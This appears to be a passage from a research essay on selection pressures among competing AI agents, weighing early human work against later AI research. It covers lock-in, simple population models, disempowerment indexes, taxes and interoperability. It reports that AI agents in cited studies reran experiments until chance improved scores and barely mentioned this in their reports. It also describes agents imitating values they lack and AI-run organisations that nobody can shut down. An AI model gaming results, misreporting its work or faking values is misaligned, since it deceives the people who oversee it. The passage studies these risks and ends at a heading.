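Selection alone does not create a deadline. In the earlier example of lax and strict agents, a new rule that reversed the lax agents' advantage after ten rounds would restore the even split in another ten. Waiting would cause twenty rounds of extra harm, but the world would recover. There is a deadline only if the winners can block the rule, or if some other form of lock-in comes first.

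Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), describes several ways such windows close. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does so much research that decades of technological progress happen within a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, there is little point in searching for drug candidates by hand. They would mostly leave nanotechnology until later too. But they list "new competitive pressures" among the challenges whose windows may close early. One such pressure, which they call a selection effect, is that reckless or unscrupulous companies and countries may grow faster.

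Some opportunities to act end when a decision sets a precedent. The last major agreement on the use of outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, and rules about what AI agents may own or sign could last just as long. A treaty can also take years to negotiate, and better AI may not speed up the negotiators much.

The third kind depends on uncertainty about who will win. Before anyone wins a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), a country may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power to a 20% chance of all of it, but afterwards the winner has no reason to share. The argument applies well to selection among AI agents, because a company will more readily accept limits on ruthless agents while it does not know whether its own agents will profit. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse do not develop the argument for competition among agents, and the uncertainty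 is already shrinking as some companies pull ahead.

On the second feature, the level of capability, selection has an unusual problem, because the market will already have selected the AI systems that are supposed to study it later. If buyers prefer assistants that play down bad news, researchers may end up with assistants that play down this problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the reverse, since they assume that users will prefer honest and reliable models. But buyers cannot quickly check a thirty-year forecast of how competition will change society, although Davidson thinks that honesty on checkable tasks may well carry over to tasks that are not checkable.

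Recent tests show which work AI still does badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days for each and $3,000 of model access. The agents did all the engineering without help. But they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and when reviewers criticised a study's design, they added caveats instead of changing it. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. A second model, tested on one of the questions, repeated most of the failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work.

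Experiments like the one by Willis and colleagues, which used thousands of automatically written strategies, are mostly engineering, and agents could probably run many more of them today. Deciding which features of a real market the simulation needs, or giving up on a design that cannot answer the question, is more like the work the agents did badly. Research on selection involves plenty of both, so AI labour will probably be able to take on the engineering first.

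Trust also limits how much of the work can be left to AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, with little or no mention of this in their reports. Owen and Bye concluded that a person has to check all such work carefully.

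If that remains true, the number of checkers will limit how much AI labour a field can use. Suppose that checking a piece of research takes a tenth as long as doing it. Then 50 people who spend all their time checking can use AI labour equivalent to 500 people, rather than 5,000, and the total effort over both periods is 550. One more person adds one unit of work in the first period and ten in the second. Those 11 units are 1/50 of the total, the same share the person would have added without any AI labour. The discount disappears because each trained person lets the field use a fixed amount of additional AI labour. It returns if AI systems learn to check each other reliably, or if the field can train new checkers quickly when it needs them.

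Whether anyone will assign AI to the problem depends on who feels the harm. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, notes that people in the United States typically pay for safety as if a life were worth about $10 million. At that rate, it estimates, they would value a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country at more than $1 trillion. Governments spend far less than that, but the demand exists and warnings could activate it. MacAskill and Trammell see no comparable demand for many improvements to the long-run future.

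Selection falls between the two. Davidson expects people who are losing their income or political influence to demand help. But they are less likely to do so if competition has also changed their values, because they may not see the result as a loss. Companies that sell the winning agents also have little reason to pay for research on the harm. In Davidson's scenario, developers do less and less of this research because the findings make them look bad. If AI labour equivalent to only 100 people goes to work on selection, the total in the example is 150. One more person today then does a third as much good as in the original figure, but still about seven times as much as in the field of 1,100.

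This fourth exception is the most persuasive for selection, and it weakens the case for waiting even if AI becomes excellent at research. It also suggests that some early work should prepare for leaving the problem to later people and AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend collecting data and framing questions so that AI can start on them sooner, and changing the rules that keep civil servants from using the best models. They also propose agreeing in advance on a trigger for action, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. For selection, a similar trigger could be when the share of company decisions that no person reviews reaches a set level.

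### How large should the discount be?

MacAskill and Trammell accept that early work is less valuable on problems that arise late in an intelligence explosion. More AI labour will go to these problems, early research on them is more likely to prove irrelevant, and the effects of early action are harder to predict. They think a large discount is often right, but that the expected value of early work can be very high even after a 90% discount.

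They offer the 90% discount as an illustration and do not derive it. In the example above, it corresponds to about a 9% chance that the window closes before the AI labour arrives, and it would cut the smaller field's advantage from 22-fold to 2.2-fold. Their argument still holds after this discount because they think improving the future is a problem on the order of 100 times larger in scale than preventing an existential catastrophe. That estimate covers everything that could make a surviving civilisation worse than it might be, of which selection is only one part. An analyst who thinks selection is no worse than an acute catastrophe would be left with at most the 2.2-fold advantage, and raising the discount to 96% would remove it.

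MacAskill and Trammell put more weight on how early work builds a field. A decade ago, there were few places to work on AI takeover or to donate to, and they were sceptical that anybody could make progress. Researchers then worked on small, current versions of the problem, and organisations grew up around that work. If the same happened with selection, the early years might mainly produce people who know enough to direct AI labour when it comes. But work on selection may have far fewer years to grow than AI safety had.

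### Faster AI research and shorter forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Before this update, even the group member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029.

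Their main evidence came from METR, which estimated that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. METR guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says much of this evidence allowed several interpretations.

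The forecasters' record also calls for some caution. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. At the time, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report three months later. They have also overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

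If the new forecast is roughly right, AI will be able to do technical research sooner, which strengthens the case for leaving that research to AI. AI's poor results on open-ended research weaken that case, but the tests used models that have since been replaced, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. People choosing work today therefore have reason to be wary of three-year research projects on selection that consist mostly of running experiments.

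Shorter forecasts also favour people who could contribute within months over newcomers who need to learn first. Under logarithmic returns, the length of the period before AI takes over does not matter by itself. One person who joins 50 others adds 2% to their effort whether they all work for one year or for four. But someone who spends the first year learning adds only 1.5% if there are four years, and nothing if there is one. MacAskill and Trammell likewise think that work in these neglected areas looks better if AI that can do most of what people do is at least three years away.

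They also make it less safe to assume that selection will be slow. Fifty rounds of replacement take about four years if companies replace their agents every month, and less than one year if they do so every week. Legislators and treaty negotiators will not speed up to match. For the table, it matters whether the important decisions come before or after useful AI labour, and faster progress could bring both forward. If companies hand over decisions as soon as the agents are good enough, while governments take years to assign any AI labour to the consequences, the decisions are more likely to come first. Faster progress then makes work on the rules for competing agents more urgent, even though it also allows much of the technical research to wait.

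## Would the effects of early work last?

Even if researchers find something useful to do about selection before AI takes over the research, later competition might undo it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi raises this problem for attempts to prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Assadi uses "value erosion", a term coined by Allan Dafoe, for an evolutionary future that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had.

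Assadi measures the tractability of value erosion by how much the best achievable effort would reduce its probability. The people who worry most about value erosion tend to believe that competition shapes history more than anyone's decisions do. If they are right, their own decisions probably won't achieve much either. Assadi therefore expects value erosion to be less tractable than more acute risks. The three-factor formula lists scale and tractability separately, but here the belief that competition shapes history is a reason to raise the estimate of scale and lower the estimate of tractability.

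### A model with two kinds of agent

A small model with invented numbers shows how this works. Some agents hold humane values and the rest do not, and humane values carry a growth disadvantage of s per generation. Let p be the humane agents' share of the population. The log-odds of that share, ln(p / (1 − p)), are zero at 50% and about −2.2 at 10%. In every generation they fall by s, so after t generations

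ln(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) − st

Suppose an ambitious programme raises the initial humane share from 10% to 50%. This adds 2.2 to the log-odds, and selection removes that gain in 2.2/s generations. If s is 1%, the share is back at 10% after 220 generations and then declines just as it would have without the programme. The programme therefore delays the decline by about 18 years if companies replace their agents every month.

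If s is 0.1%, the delay is 2,200 generations, and if s is 10%, it is 22. Stronger selection raises the stakes because humane values disappear sooner, but it shortens the delay in the same proportion. An analyst who assumes strong selection when estimating scale must therefore assume it when estimating tractability too.

The table shows the share humane agents would still have if competition ended after various numbers of generations. In the last column, they again start at 10%, but with half the disadvantage.

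| Competition ends after | Start at 10%, s = 1% | Start at 50%, s = 1% | Start at 10%, s = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 generations | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 generations | 3.9% | 27% | 6.3% |
| 440 generations | 0.14% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 generations | 0.0005% | 0.0045% | 0.075% |

For the first 440 generations, the head start does more good than halving the disadvantage. After that, halving the disadvantage does more, though the humane share still shrinks towards zero. Only removing the disadvantage or ending the competition stops the decline. If competition ends after 100 generations, the head start permanently leaves humane agents with 27% instead of 3.9%. So how long the effects of early work on values last depends heavily on whether, and how soon, anyone stops the competition.

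### When the disadvantage is not constant

In the model, s does not depend on how common humane agents are. Real ecosystems often work differently. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* describes how other species specialise in countering whichever species is doing best, which shrinks that species' advantage and lets many species coexist. If AI agents compete in this way, humane agents might do better as they became rarer and so never disappear. This would make selection less dangerous, but it would not make a head start last. In the simplest case, populations that began with 10% and 50% humane agents would end up with the same share of them.

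Humane agents could also do better as they become more common. Suppose they refuse to deal with agents that cheat. When they make up 10% of a market, the boycott mostly hurts their own business, but at 50% it may hurt the cheats more. If the tipping point is 30%, raising the humane share from 10% to 50% changes the outcome permanently, while raising it to 25% only delays their decline. This is a version of Feng's point that norms become more effective as more people adopt them. A tipping point would also favour large, concentrated efforts over small ones. Whether markets for AI agents have such tipping points is unknown, and the answer matters more to the value of early work than the exact size of s does.

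### Agents that compete now and act on their values later

The model also assumes that humane values always slow an agent down. Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good* (2013) gives a reason to doubt this. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people and one that wants to fill it with copies of itself both need resources first. If both plan well, both will gather and defend resources, so selection will not favour either set of values, and s in the model will fall to zero.

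Christiano argues that selection would favour patience instead. Investors who can wait end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about government in a hundred years will use their influence to shape it. He thinks most selfish preferences concern the near future, while people's preferences about the distant future are mostly altruistic. He therefore expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

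Evolution has not worked this way so far, he says, because animals plan only over short distances and times, and because people cannot pass on their values reliably. Children are "very lossy copies" of their parents. A charitable foundation that is meant to last has to hire new staff, who gradually pull it towards the values of the population it hires from. Machines may be able to make successors that share their values exactly. Agents that care about the future would have strong reason to do this. As they gained influence, they could eventually drive the rate of value drift towards zero.

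If this is right, there is less need for specialists in selection. Christiano concluded that he was more concerned with keeping the future free of disruptions than with helping altruism win. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, criticises Christiano's argument but also holds that the better we expect the future to be, the more important it is to survive to see it, for example by reducing the risk of extinction.

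A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that people could build such far-sighted agents in time, since agents with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. But he acknowledged that he had not addressed the short term, when values could change in important ways, particularly during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle this transition well at between 50% and 90%, and called it an important thing to work on.

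So it matters how fast s falls. Suppose it starts at 1% and halves every 100 generations. The log-odds fall by only about 1.4 in total, however long the competition lasts. A humane share that started at 50% would settle at about 19%, and one that started at 10% would settle at about 2.5%. In this case, a head start has a permanent effect even though nobody ends the competition. Early work is most useful if agents will become good long-term planners soon, but not so soon that there is nothing left to protect.

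Agents can also imitate values they don't have. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* argued that a sufficiently capable AI doesn't need to be curious or playful, because it can work out when acting curious or playful would be useful. The same goes for friendship, so a market that rewards friendly behaviour may fill up with agents that imitate it but value something else.

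Humane agents that imitate ruthless rivals also do much of the harm that the rivals would have done, at least until they can stop without losing out to them. If competition never eases, that may never happen. Christiano's later calculation about reinvestment suggests that humane agents could spend a few per cent of their income on their values and lose influence only slowly. But the calculation covers only the influence lost by spending money, and an agent may lose far more by refusing to lie or break the law.

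### Has any generation chosen its long-run future?

Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, points out that nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery and stricter social hierarchies should follow. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, as Assadi notes, but farming fed more people from the same land, and larger groups tended to win fights over territory. Garfinkel argues that as long as competition is strong or values drift substantially at random, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future".

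If he is right, humanity has never controlled its long-run future, so it would not lose that control by mishandling AI. But it could miss a rare chance to gain control by coordinating and then making some decisions permanent. One reply in the thread suggested that AI will take control one way or another, so this may be the only chance humanity gets. Garfinkel adds that missing the chance is bad only if the people who had it would have chosen something better than what competition produces.

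He also doubts that changes in values have driven history. He thinks that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC as it did. To a significant degree, values followed technological and economic change. This weakens the case for trying to spread good values among today's agents, because the next generation of technology may reward quite different values.

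A commenter gave vegetarianism as a counterexample, since it has been much more common in India than in China for centuries. Garfinkel agreed that cultural differences can be important and persistent. For example, Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. He still thinks technology matters more over long enough periods. But if some values become permanent within the next century, an influence that lasts a few hundred years is long enough to affect which ones do.

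### Three ways to stop the competition

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** A single authority could ban practices that give their users an advantage but lead somewhere people do not want to go.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** States or other actors could agree on such limits and enforce them without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. They policed the system themselves.
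- **Strong defensive advantage.** A group that rivals cannot conquer can afford to ignore them. Until ships could reach the most remote islands, hunter-gatherers there had nothing to fear from farmers.

None of these is easy to bring about. There has never been a world government, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time Earth will remain habitable. It could also become a tyranny that outlasts any earlier one, since its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. For this reason, Assadi thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising.

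Coordination often fails because the parties cannot prove how strong they are without revealing sensitive information, or cannot bind themselves to keep a promise. AI might help through "treaty bots", which rivals would build together to enforce an agreement, but each side would have to trust the other's engineers. In a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament, entrants wrote inspection software that appeared sound but was designed to give false results. The winning program could make an object with a tiny amount of fissile material register as a real weapon. Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence over attack.

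If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

An analyst who gives each condition a 30% chance at its step must accept at least a 34% chance of an evolutionary future. To lower the bound to 1%, the analyst would have to give each condition about a 78% chance. These figures are invented, and Assadi does not argue for any particular ones. The bound assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of AI for long enough, and should be lower if an acute catastrophe may come first.

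Christiano's argument is a reason to doubt the claim that one of the three is necessary. If agents with different values compete equally well, competition can continue without deciding which values win. Assadi discusses such agents in the case where defense has the advantage, and assumes that they compete hard until they are safe from rivals and only then act on their values. This seems right for values that take a lot of resources to act on, but values that take few might survive even if the agents are never safe.

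The bound is of limited use to someone deciding where to work, because it gives the size of the risk but not how much one more person can change it. If all three conditions are very unlikely, the risk is high, but a small field also has little hope of bringing any of them about. Extra work has the best prospects when an agreement is possible but far from certain.

### How early choices could become permanent

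In the past, values changed partly because people died, their successors disagreed with them, and new technology upset their plans. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI able to do all human work could remove most of these causes, which would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Such an institution would store its values in AI minds, which could judge cases that no written rule covered. It would keep copies in many places and correct errors by running each calculation several times and taking the most common answer. The AI systems might still change as they learned about the world. To catch this, the institution could restart an original copy, give it the facts and ask whether it approved of what the later systems were doing. Finnveden and colleagues consider the argument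 about storage solid but are somewhat less certain that goals would stay stable. They claim all this is feasible but say little about how likely it is.

However, accurate copying leaves values exposed to competition, and it makes selection more effective because successful agents pass on their values intact. Christiano similarly observes that once agents can determine their successors' values, evolution can act on those values directly.

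Finnveden and colleagues deal with competition mainly by assuming that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. The institution can then use slow, carefully tested AI, because it can stop anyone from using faster, less reliable systems. They also suggest that values might become stable with less effort if, among other things, AI systems competed equally well whatever their goals, which is also Christiano's condition. So they give good reasons to think an end to competition could last, but much weaker ones to think humane values would survive if competition continued.

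MacAskill defends early work more directly in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he answers the objection that the effects of anything we do now, short of preventing extinction, will eventually "wash out". His argument requires effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, last for a large part of civilisation's future and make that future predictably better or worse. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses two simple models to examine a related worry, that the long-run effects of our actions are too hard to predict to guide decisions.

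He thinks several developments could produce such effects. Leaders who do not age could hold power indefinitely. People could design successors who share their values, or alter their own minds so that no argument would ever change them. Two countries could build AI systems that enforce a treaty on both. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first may keep them, and how they are first divided could determine who holds power from then on.

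Some of these would help to satisfy Assadi's conditions, but all of them could also make bad values permanent. Whoever cares most about expansion might have an advantage in the race for star systems. MacAskill warns that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic. Early work could therefore do permanent harm if it hastens a settlement that can't be undone.

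Permanence can be achieved in stages. A government that can secure its position for ten years may use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks someone could probably achieve it already. He expects the uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is his personal judgement and is not derived from a model.

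MacAskill and Assadi draw opposite conclusions from the possibility that technological progress will one day end. MacAskill expects stability, because no new invention would upset the existing order. Assadi points out that rapid change may be what has kept selection from running to completion. Once technology stops changing, the institutions best suited to it have time to replace all others. Who is right depends on whether competition ends before technological progress does. If it does, the values dominant at that point could last, but otherwise selection could be even more thorough than it is now.

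The wash-out objection also counts against some work on acute risks. MacAskill thinks that if people died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably evolve to build a civilisation. He also thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth around 75% less than it seems. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation too, so preventing a takeover has lasting value only if that civilisation would be worse than ours. Analysts who believe it would be worse accept that an event in our lifetimes can change the quality of the distant future. They can still argue that selection is harder to influence than a takeover, but they can't consistently argue that only effects on survival last.

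### Which early work would last?

Early work that gives humane agents a larger initial share has a lasting effect if competition ends, or stops depending on values, within roughly 1/s generations, where s is the humane agents' competitive disadvantage per generation. With a 1% disadvantage and monthly replacement, that is about eight years. The effect also lasts if the larger share takes humane agents past a tipping point. Otherwise the work delays their decline, which is still useful if people use the time to negotiate.

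Work on the rules of competition does not depend on a head start, but the rules have to survive until lock-in. If there is a 1% chance each year that a war, a change of government or a new technology ends a rule, the rule has an 82% chance of surviving 20 years and a 13% chance of surviving 200. If faster AI progress brings lock-in closer, the rules are more likely to survive until then.

Faster-growing agents cannot outcompete knowledge, such as a finding about which rules hold up under competition, though the finding may become irrelevant or go unread. It can have a permanent effect without changing any agent's values today if it reaches whoever eventually decides the terms of competition and they want to use it.

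## What could be done now, and is any of it working?

Proposals for work on selection are easy to find, although many people who choose not to work on it say that nothing useful can be done. Kulveit and colleagues sort their proposals into four groups: measuring how much influence people and AI systems have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening that of people, and "ecosystem alignment", or research on how to keep a whole civilisation of people and AI systems serving human values. Since they published the list in early 2025, researchers have produced some measurements and several models and simulations. Nobody seems to have shown that any of this work changes which AI agents spread.

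### Measuring who has influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, the money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture they create. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index.

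The developers of such an index would have to choose indicators, record a baseline while people still run most institutions, and ask forecasters to predict each indicator. A government or company would also have to commit to some response if the index passed a set level. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI through society, readiness for advanced AI in 2030, and threats to democracy in the United States. All three are relevant, but none measures disempowerment itself. A small independent website, *Tracking AI Influence*, also collects indicators.

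An index with accurate numbers can still be a poor measure of lost influence if it rises with every popular product. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed metrics don't separate uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may gain or lose control over what they build.

One remedy is to test the people who are supposed to be in charge. An organisation slips decisions that ought to be rejected into an overseer's queue and counts how many the overseer approves. If, say, 5 of 100 planted errors got through this year and 40 next year, official records would still show that a person had signed off on every decision, but the sign-off would be much weaker evidence that the person had checked it properly. Any hospital or bank could run this test without waiting for a law. A commenter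 warned that it would mostly catch the failures that testers expect. It would miss an overseer who spots a problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, proposes a more general measure based on decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority (an example not taken from the report), any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten such groups of three. The table shows what happens to those ten groups as AI systems take over seats.

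| Seats held by AI | Groups of three people | Mixed groups | Groups of three AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

If a five-member committee decides by majority and has two AI members, the three people can still pass anything they agree on. If a third AI system replaces one of the people, the AI systems can pass anything they agree on, and the people can pass nothing without an AI system's vote. Counting AI seats would not reveal this shift in control. It would also miss AI systems that hold no seats but choose which options the committee sees, which Moon and Boudreaux treat as a separate way for people to lose control. They recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions and regular checks on whether an organisation could still return to human decision-making. They have a model,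 but say that no widely accepted metrics exist yet.

Researchers do have measurements for individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, since the kind of people who give ratings may have changed.

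Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. Developers train models partly on human feedback, so a trait that earns better ratings may become more common in the next model. In the Price equation, that would be a positive covariance between the trait and success. The evidence is indirect because the study measured ratings, not sales, and did not track which models gained users. A developer could collect the missing data by recording each version's traits and how many people keep using it.

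### Forecasts from models that know only the past

Duvenaud has also worked on a way to test long-range forecasts. Researchers take a language model trained only on text up to 1930, ask it how likely various newspaper headlines from 1940 are, and adjust the prompts and supporting software until its forecasts improve. They then use the same setup with a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask about 2035. Duvenaud hopes for forecasts that depend on policy, such as what will happen if countries do or don't coordinate. He thinks politicians would find it easier to defend agreements that involve sacrifices if a neutral forecaster that everyone trusted had warned what would happen without them.

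The first part now exists. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, released a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. They measured the model's surprisal (how improbable a text is under the model) on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found a similar rise with a separate model of about 7 billion parameters and 2,344 events, while a modern model's surprisal stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

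These results show that the models have little information about events after their cutoff, but not that they can predict those events, because a model with no foresight would also show surprise. A better test would be whether larger models have a smaller gap in surprise between events just before and just after the cutoff. If the gap doesn't shrink with size, or shrinks only because later facts have leaked into the training text, this part of the project has failed. Such leaks are common. For example, the talkie model has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some documents had wrong dates or modern introductions.

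Scanning errors in old text are another difficulty. Training on text from conventional scanning software is only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raises that to about 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest of its kind. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that historical models did best when tests scored the likelihood they assigned to answers, but could not compete with commercial models when they had to write the answers themselves.

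A model that forecasts the 1940s well might still help little with selection among AI agents, because nothing in its training text resembles millions of software agents competing for customers. Nobody can check its forecasts about a treaty that a government rejected either, since the historical record covers only what followed the policy the government chose. Duvenaud said his greatest fear was spending his time on enjoyable technical problems instead of the ones that matter.

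### Rules and taxes

People can use forecasts and indexes to see that selection is going badly, but changing what competition rewards takes other measures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI-generated revenue progressively. Governments would spend part of the tax on keeping people involved in important sectors.

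Suppose that a fully automated firm can do a job for 100 and a firm that keeps human reviewers needs 110. A tax of 10 on the automated firm removes its advantage. If better AI later cuts the automated firm's cost to 50, while slow human reviewers keep its rival at 100, the tax has to rise to 50. The reward for evading the tax rises just as much. (The figures are invented, but Kulveit and colleagues make the same general point: the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.)

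Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reviews these proposals in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He supports trying the tax but asks how anyone would separate AI income from human income once people work mostly under AI direction. An AI system barred from owning assets could pay a person to hold them. Overseers will approve whatever the AI proposes if they know that it makes better decisions and that their employer will replace them if they slow things down.

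An effective tax would also help create the kind of state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about, one that is funded by AI profits and has little need of its citizens. They call this "shifting the burden", and they expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. A co-author later wrote that red tape was basically doomed in the long term but pretty crucial in the short term.

For a tax to weaken selection, legislatures have to define AI revenue, tax authorities have to find it, and enough other countries have to do the same. The tax fails if business moves to untaxed firms, or if people in the subsidised jobs approve AI work without checking it. The planted-error test could detect the second failure cheaply, which is a good reason to develop it before governments write the rules.

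### Letting others retrain the models

Ryan Greenblatt, who doubts that gradual disempowerment would leave all humans powerless, nevertheless suggested what to do about it in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. His first choice is mandatory interoperability, which would let outside firms retrain an AI company's models without owning them:

1. A law or a strong norm requires AI companies to give outsiders deep access for customising their models, well beyond writing prompts.
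2. Independent inspectors check that the access is genuine, or the companies deposit their models with secure third parties that provide it.
3. Many firms sell their own versions and compete, among other things, on how faithfully each version serves its user.
4. A separate layer of safeguards blocks dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, and the AI companies lose the power to cut off customers for other reasons.

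Greenblatt compares this proposal to telecoms rules that separate a network from the services that run on it, and to web browsers that share the Chromium code. The nearest existing project he mentions is NDIF, which gives researchers access to models' inner workings but at first focused on studying models rather than customising them. He spent about an hour and a half on the whole post, so the proposal is an outline for others to develop.

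One commenter objected that access for retraining does nothing about the more advanced models that companies keep for themselves. Greenblatt would address that separately, by pressing companies to release models more often. Another commenter saw a clear benefit in letting the public customise models that are too dangerous to publish in full.

The effect on selection is harder to judge. Interoperability adds variety and competition, which both drive selection, and gives buyers more say over which variants spread. This helps if buyers reward loyalty. But the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest many users like conversations that weaken their own judgement, and a hundred competing firms might supply those faster than one cautious company. Researchers could run a six-month trial and ask users whether they still approve of what their model got them to do. If the versions that gain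 the most users also cause the most regret, interoperability has made selection worse.

Greenblatt's second choice is to give everyone an AI representative. Commenters on this post doubted that most people would get one in time. Company lawyers and government departments will use AI better than the average citizen as long as skill at using it matters, and by the time AI is so good that skill no longer matters, the citizen may already have lost the power to bargain. Another commenter asked what one person's modest model could do against a government running tens of thousands of better ones. The most hopeful reply was that powerful parties, agencies and companies want different laws, and some of them would gain from an alliance with ordinary people.

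### Research on systems of many agents

Researchers can already simulate small economies of AI agents, and the experiment by Willis and colleagues shows how these simulations can test claims about selection. The author who called red tape doomed has also published a list of research projects, and expects that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. The projects range from collecting indicators to studying how property rights have broken down in the past. The most ambitious is a formal theory of how a society and its members shape each other's values. The author's best guess is that people will have to wait for AI to solve that one.

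Theoretical work has also begun to produce disagreements that further research could settle. In 2025, Duvenaud helped organise a workshop on whether any good social arrangements would be stable once AI can do all human work. One invited speaker argued that competition between states limits how much they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another applicant responded with a game-theory model in which two rival powers keep spending heavily on welfare and the arrangement is stable. Neither shows what will happen with dozens of states and thousands of companies, but a researcher could now vary the number of players in the model to see when the good outcome disappears.

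At the same workshop, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt made a more practical proposal, which was to fill the internet with high-quality examples of AI systems doing valuable work ethically. Anyone who later trained a model on internet text would get a better-behaved one by default and would need extra effort to make it worse. In the earlier model, this would give humane agents a larger initial share, which competition could still erode. Duvenaud didn't think the proposal would fully solve anything, but he took it as a sign that good people who think hard about these questions can make progress.

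Duvenaud supports developing coordination tools faster, but notes that AI systems may find them easier to use than people do. Software that lets strangers form an organisation without a central authority could also let AI agents form one that nobody can shut down. An experiment on such a tool should therefore compare how much it helps groups of people and groups of AI agents.

### The case that little can be done

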